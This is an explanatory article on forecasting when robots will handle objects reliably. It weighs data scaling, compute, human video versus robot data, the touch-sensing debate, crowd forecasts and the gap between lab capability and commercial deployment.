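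Computing power looks less scarce than data. Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% as much training compute as the leading AI models in other fields. It estimates that training compute for the leading manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to August 2025. Many of those models include a language or video model already trained by someone else, so the trend partly reflects progress outside robotics. In November 2025, Generalist's system could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, enough to cover its entire dataset in under five days.

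Figure nevertheless expects to need far more. It has committed $3.5 billion to computing under a deal for up to 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to The Rundown's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*. The first are due in the second half of 2027, so any robot that benefits from them will come later.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's comparison suggested a much longer wait for robotics. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. (Fifteen trillion word fragments, a typical amount of text for a large model in 2024, would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute.) The largest robot dataset contained about a year of data and had taken about a year to collect. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, it would take 100,000 years to collect a robot dataset as large as the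 vision-language model's.

By September 2026, Figure's uploads alone had cut the time needed to collect 100,000 years of video to 48 years, assuming a constant upload rate. If uploads grew fourfold each year, it would take about three years, or four and a half if only 12% of the video were usable.

Goldberg, however, was counting recordings that combine video with a robot's motor commands, which human video lacks. He considered the hand positions that software extracts from internet videos too noisy for reliable training. Index videos are recorded specifically for training, which helps, but software still has to estimate the motion. GEN-1 is stronger evidence against Goldberg's view, because it reached 99% success on three tasks with no robot data in its pretraining and about an hour of it per task afterwards. Human recordings can evidently replace much of the robot data he thought necessary,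 at least for some tasks.

The target of 100,000 years is also arbitrary. It is the amount that language models used, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as much. GEN-1's pretraining data amounts to about 57 years. A robot might need less data than a language model because it doesn't need chemistry or French, or more because an hour of folding towels teaches less than an hour of reading. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026), an interview, repeated the argument and placed more emphasis on friction and touch, which extra hours of video would not supply.

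Goldberg does not deny that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he proposes getting there sooner by selling robots that combine trained models with conventional engineering, then saving the data they record at work. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. Customers in effect pay for this data, so the supply could grow without the labour costs in the table. But a robot would learn little about making beds from data on sorting parcels.

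### A worked forecast

Suppose the imaginary company's data grows fourfold a year. Potter cites an Epoch AI estimate that training sets for language models doubled every six months from the early 2010s, which is about the same rate. A company that has to record its own data would find that pace hard to match.

With a scaling exponent of 0.5, the tenfold cut in failures takes 100 times the data and about 3.3 years, until spring 2030. With an exponent of 0.25, it takes 10,000 times the data and about 6.6 years, until summer 2033. If the data supply only doubled each year, both waits would be twice as long. The table adds better methods and includes an exponent of 0.1, close to DYNA-2's 0.08.

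| Yearly gain from methods | Wait, exponent 0.5 | Wait, exponent 0.25 | Wait, exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| Each hour worth 2 times as much | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 11.1 years |
| Each hour worth 5 times as much | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 7.7 years |
| Each hour worth 10 times as much | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 6.2 years |

If better methods make each hour of data more than four times as useful every year, they contribute more to the forecast than the growth in data does. They also remove much of the cost of collecting data. With a fivefold yearly gain and an exponent of 0.25, the company would need about 70 times its present data instead of 10,000 times.

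Nobody has measured how much better methods improve robot performance each year, but the step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 shows how much they can matter. In November 2025, GEN-0 failed 36% of its attempts at the three tasks that Generalist later used to compare the two models. Five months later, Generalist announced a 1% failure rate for GEN-1. A forecast from GEN-0, using an exponent of 0.3 and data growing fourfold a year, would have put that rate 8.6 years away, in about the middle of 2034.

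That test favors the methods, because Generalist chose which tasks to announce and says that other tasks fell short of 99%. The improvement may also not be repeatable, since a company gets the large drop in failures from introducing reinforcement learning only once, and its next improvement may be much smaller. A yearly multiplier is therefore only a convenient summary of a few irregular jumps.

Forethought, a research group, argues more generally that data will not hold AI back for long, because software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data. It expects that a learning algorithm that AI designs in a data centre will also work on physical tasks. If so, the lower rows of the table are the relevant ones. But engineers would still have to test the resulting policies on real robots, and distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes thousands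 of attempts.

The target success rate affects the forecast as much as the methods do. If the company wanted 99% success instead of 96%, the wait without better methods would rise from 3.3 to 5.3 years with an exponent of 0.5, and from 6.6 to 10.6 years with an exponent of 0.25. A floor under the failure rate would matter more. Suppose 2% of attempts fail for reasons that more data can't fix, such as a missing sensor. With an exponent of 0.5, the robot would take 4.2 years to reach 96% and would never reach 99%.

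### What the data may be missing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, believes such a floor exists and is high. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, and that companies filming people's hands record no touch data. On this view, more video improves what a robot can learn by looking, but the robot still handles objects clumsily.

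Robots have since done more without touch than this argument suggests. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that a Physical Intelligence robot opened a lockbox and a door with keys, apparently without force sensing. It took about five times as long as a person, and success across the company's set of difficult tasks averaged around 52%. Results like these rule out the strongest version of Brooks's claim but not a floor at 5% or 10%. A company could look for such a floor by training the same policy with and without touch sensors on increasing amounts of data. If Brooks is right, the policy without touch will level off first.

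Vedder expects robot learning to follow the history of language models, which improved first by imitating more and more web text, then by imitating carefully chosen examples, and finally through reinforcement learning. He places robotics between the first two stages and describes it as "science rich and data poor". He also expects imitation to fall short on its own, because people cannot keep correcting a robot on every new task until it becomes reliable. He proposes building simulations of real scenes, letting the policy practise there, and then returning it to the real robot.

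If Vedder is right, imitation curves can forecast how good a robot will be when it starts practising, but not how good it will become. Goldberg disagrees with him about simulation, arguing that it works well for flying and walking but is unreliable for handling objects, because contact depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that engineers can hardly measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Vedder gives no date for his forecast, which depends on this problem being solved.

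Vedder writes that GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model to include both egocentric video and teleoperation data in its pretraining. If he is right, some of its skill with robots may come from the same kinds of recordings that robot companies collect. Its results still couldn't be plotted on those companies' curves, because OpenAI has not published how many hours of this data it used.

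Playground extrapolates results over time and ignores inputs. The best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC's real robots. Playground projects that the leading system will complete about nine in ten if the pace since September 2026 holds for a year, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. The odds of completing a task would rise 81-fold in the first case, from 1:9 to 9:1, but only threefold in the second.

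The faster projection relies on a three-month trend, and most of the gain in that trend came from two releases eight days apart. It also assumes that ratings based mostly on simulated tests will keep predicting success on real robots. The slower projection uses two years of data and is a safer basis for planning, although the same method would have missed the jump in late 2026. Playground also projects that each completed task will take about 3 minutes and cost $12, down from 30 minutes and $115. All of the savings would come from fewer failed attempts, with the robot working at its current speed.

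### Forecasts with dates

Few robot forecasts are specific enough to check, but one comes due at the end of 2026. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki wrote that by then robots could handle objects at human speed, with at least 90% reliability on general real-world tasks. As of early December, no published test comes close. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts at three chores and took more than five minutes to fold four towels. GEN-1 is both fast and reliable, but on a handful of tasks it had trained for. Rintamaki's forecast is harder to score because it says only that robots "could" reach this level.

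A pessimistic forecast also failed. State of AI, a yearly review of the field, predicted that investors would lose interest in humanoid robots, but they didn't. The review attributes the error to confusing whether humanoids would succeed commercially with whether investors would keep funding the attempt.

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, has several relevant questions. By July 2026, 112 people had predicted whether a commercially available, general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030. They put the chance at 74%, up from 42% in October 2025. The other estimates below date from October and November 2025, before most of the results in the table of datasets and long before GPT-6 Astra.

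| Event | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches a kindergartner at building with Lego | March 2027 | April 2025 to January 2030 |
| Tesla's humanoid on sale to US consumers | May 2029 | July 2027 to June 2033 |
| Reliable, general household robot | April 2032 | March 2029 to December 2037 |
| General-purpose robot arm for under $1,000 | July 2032 | Not stated |
| Robot that can safely change a nappy | July 2041 | November 2033 to September 2061 |

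The household estimate on Metaculus falls between the hypothetical company's two dates, 2030 and 2033. That agreement means little, because the Metaculus range covers nearly nine years and only 53 people answered. Metaculus's Lego question is the most useful to watch, because it has 219 forecasters and its median estimate is only months away.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance that China would be able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of that year. AgiBot announced its 5,000th robot that December, so they were probably right, depending on how the question defines mass production. But they were forecasting manufacturing two months ahead, which doesn't show how well anyone can predict what robots will do in 2032.

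Forecasts about AI in general have a better-documented record. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had been much too cautious, AI experts less so, and company leaders slightly too optimistic. His best-known examples concern company revenue and a mathematics benchmark, which reveal little about robots. The capability chapters of Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cover software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather, but not robots. Mathematics forecasts that were too slow don't justify moving every robot forecast earlier, because software can check a proof in seconds, while a robot trial often requires someone to reset the objects afterward.

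### Capability and deployment

A robot that can do a job may still be years from doing it commercially. Rivière and Denain at Epoch AI graded tasks by how close robots were to commercial use in February 2026.

| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In production | Over 99% reliable, according to interviews with roboticists |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | About 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
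| Inserting keys, cards or earphones | Severe limits in the lab | Individual successes, none shown to transfer to new objects |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | One type of plank, with a person doing the screwing |

The warehouse robots came first, though they are not the most capable in the table, because a warehouse owner can arrange the building around them, keep people out of the way and have staff deal with the exceptions. Amazon's Vulcan robot works in an area without people and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Goldberg reports that Ambi's sorting machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, but customers still use them because a person can pick it up.

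Homes have none of these advantages. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. The imaginary company's robot would pass that threshold at 96%. But if it did 20 chores a day, it would fail at about six a week, and the owner's opinion of it would depend on whether a failure meant a crumpled towel or a broken glass. An average success rate doesn't distinguish these, so a safety regulator or insurer would need separate evidence about the worst failures.

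Price and manufacturing add their own delays. In October 2025, the median estimate on Metaculus was that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic work before 2031, down from 4.7 million in November 2024. Only 23 people answered in 2025 and 17 in 2024, and the middle half of the 2024 estimates ran from 1.6 to 11.3 million. Scaling curves can't narrow that range much, because they contain no information about motors, batteries, repair costs or what families will pay for a household robot.
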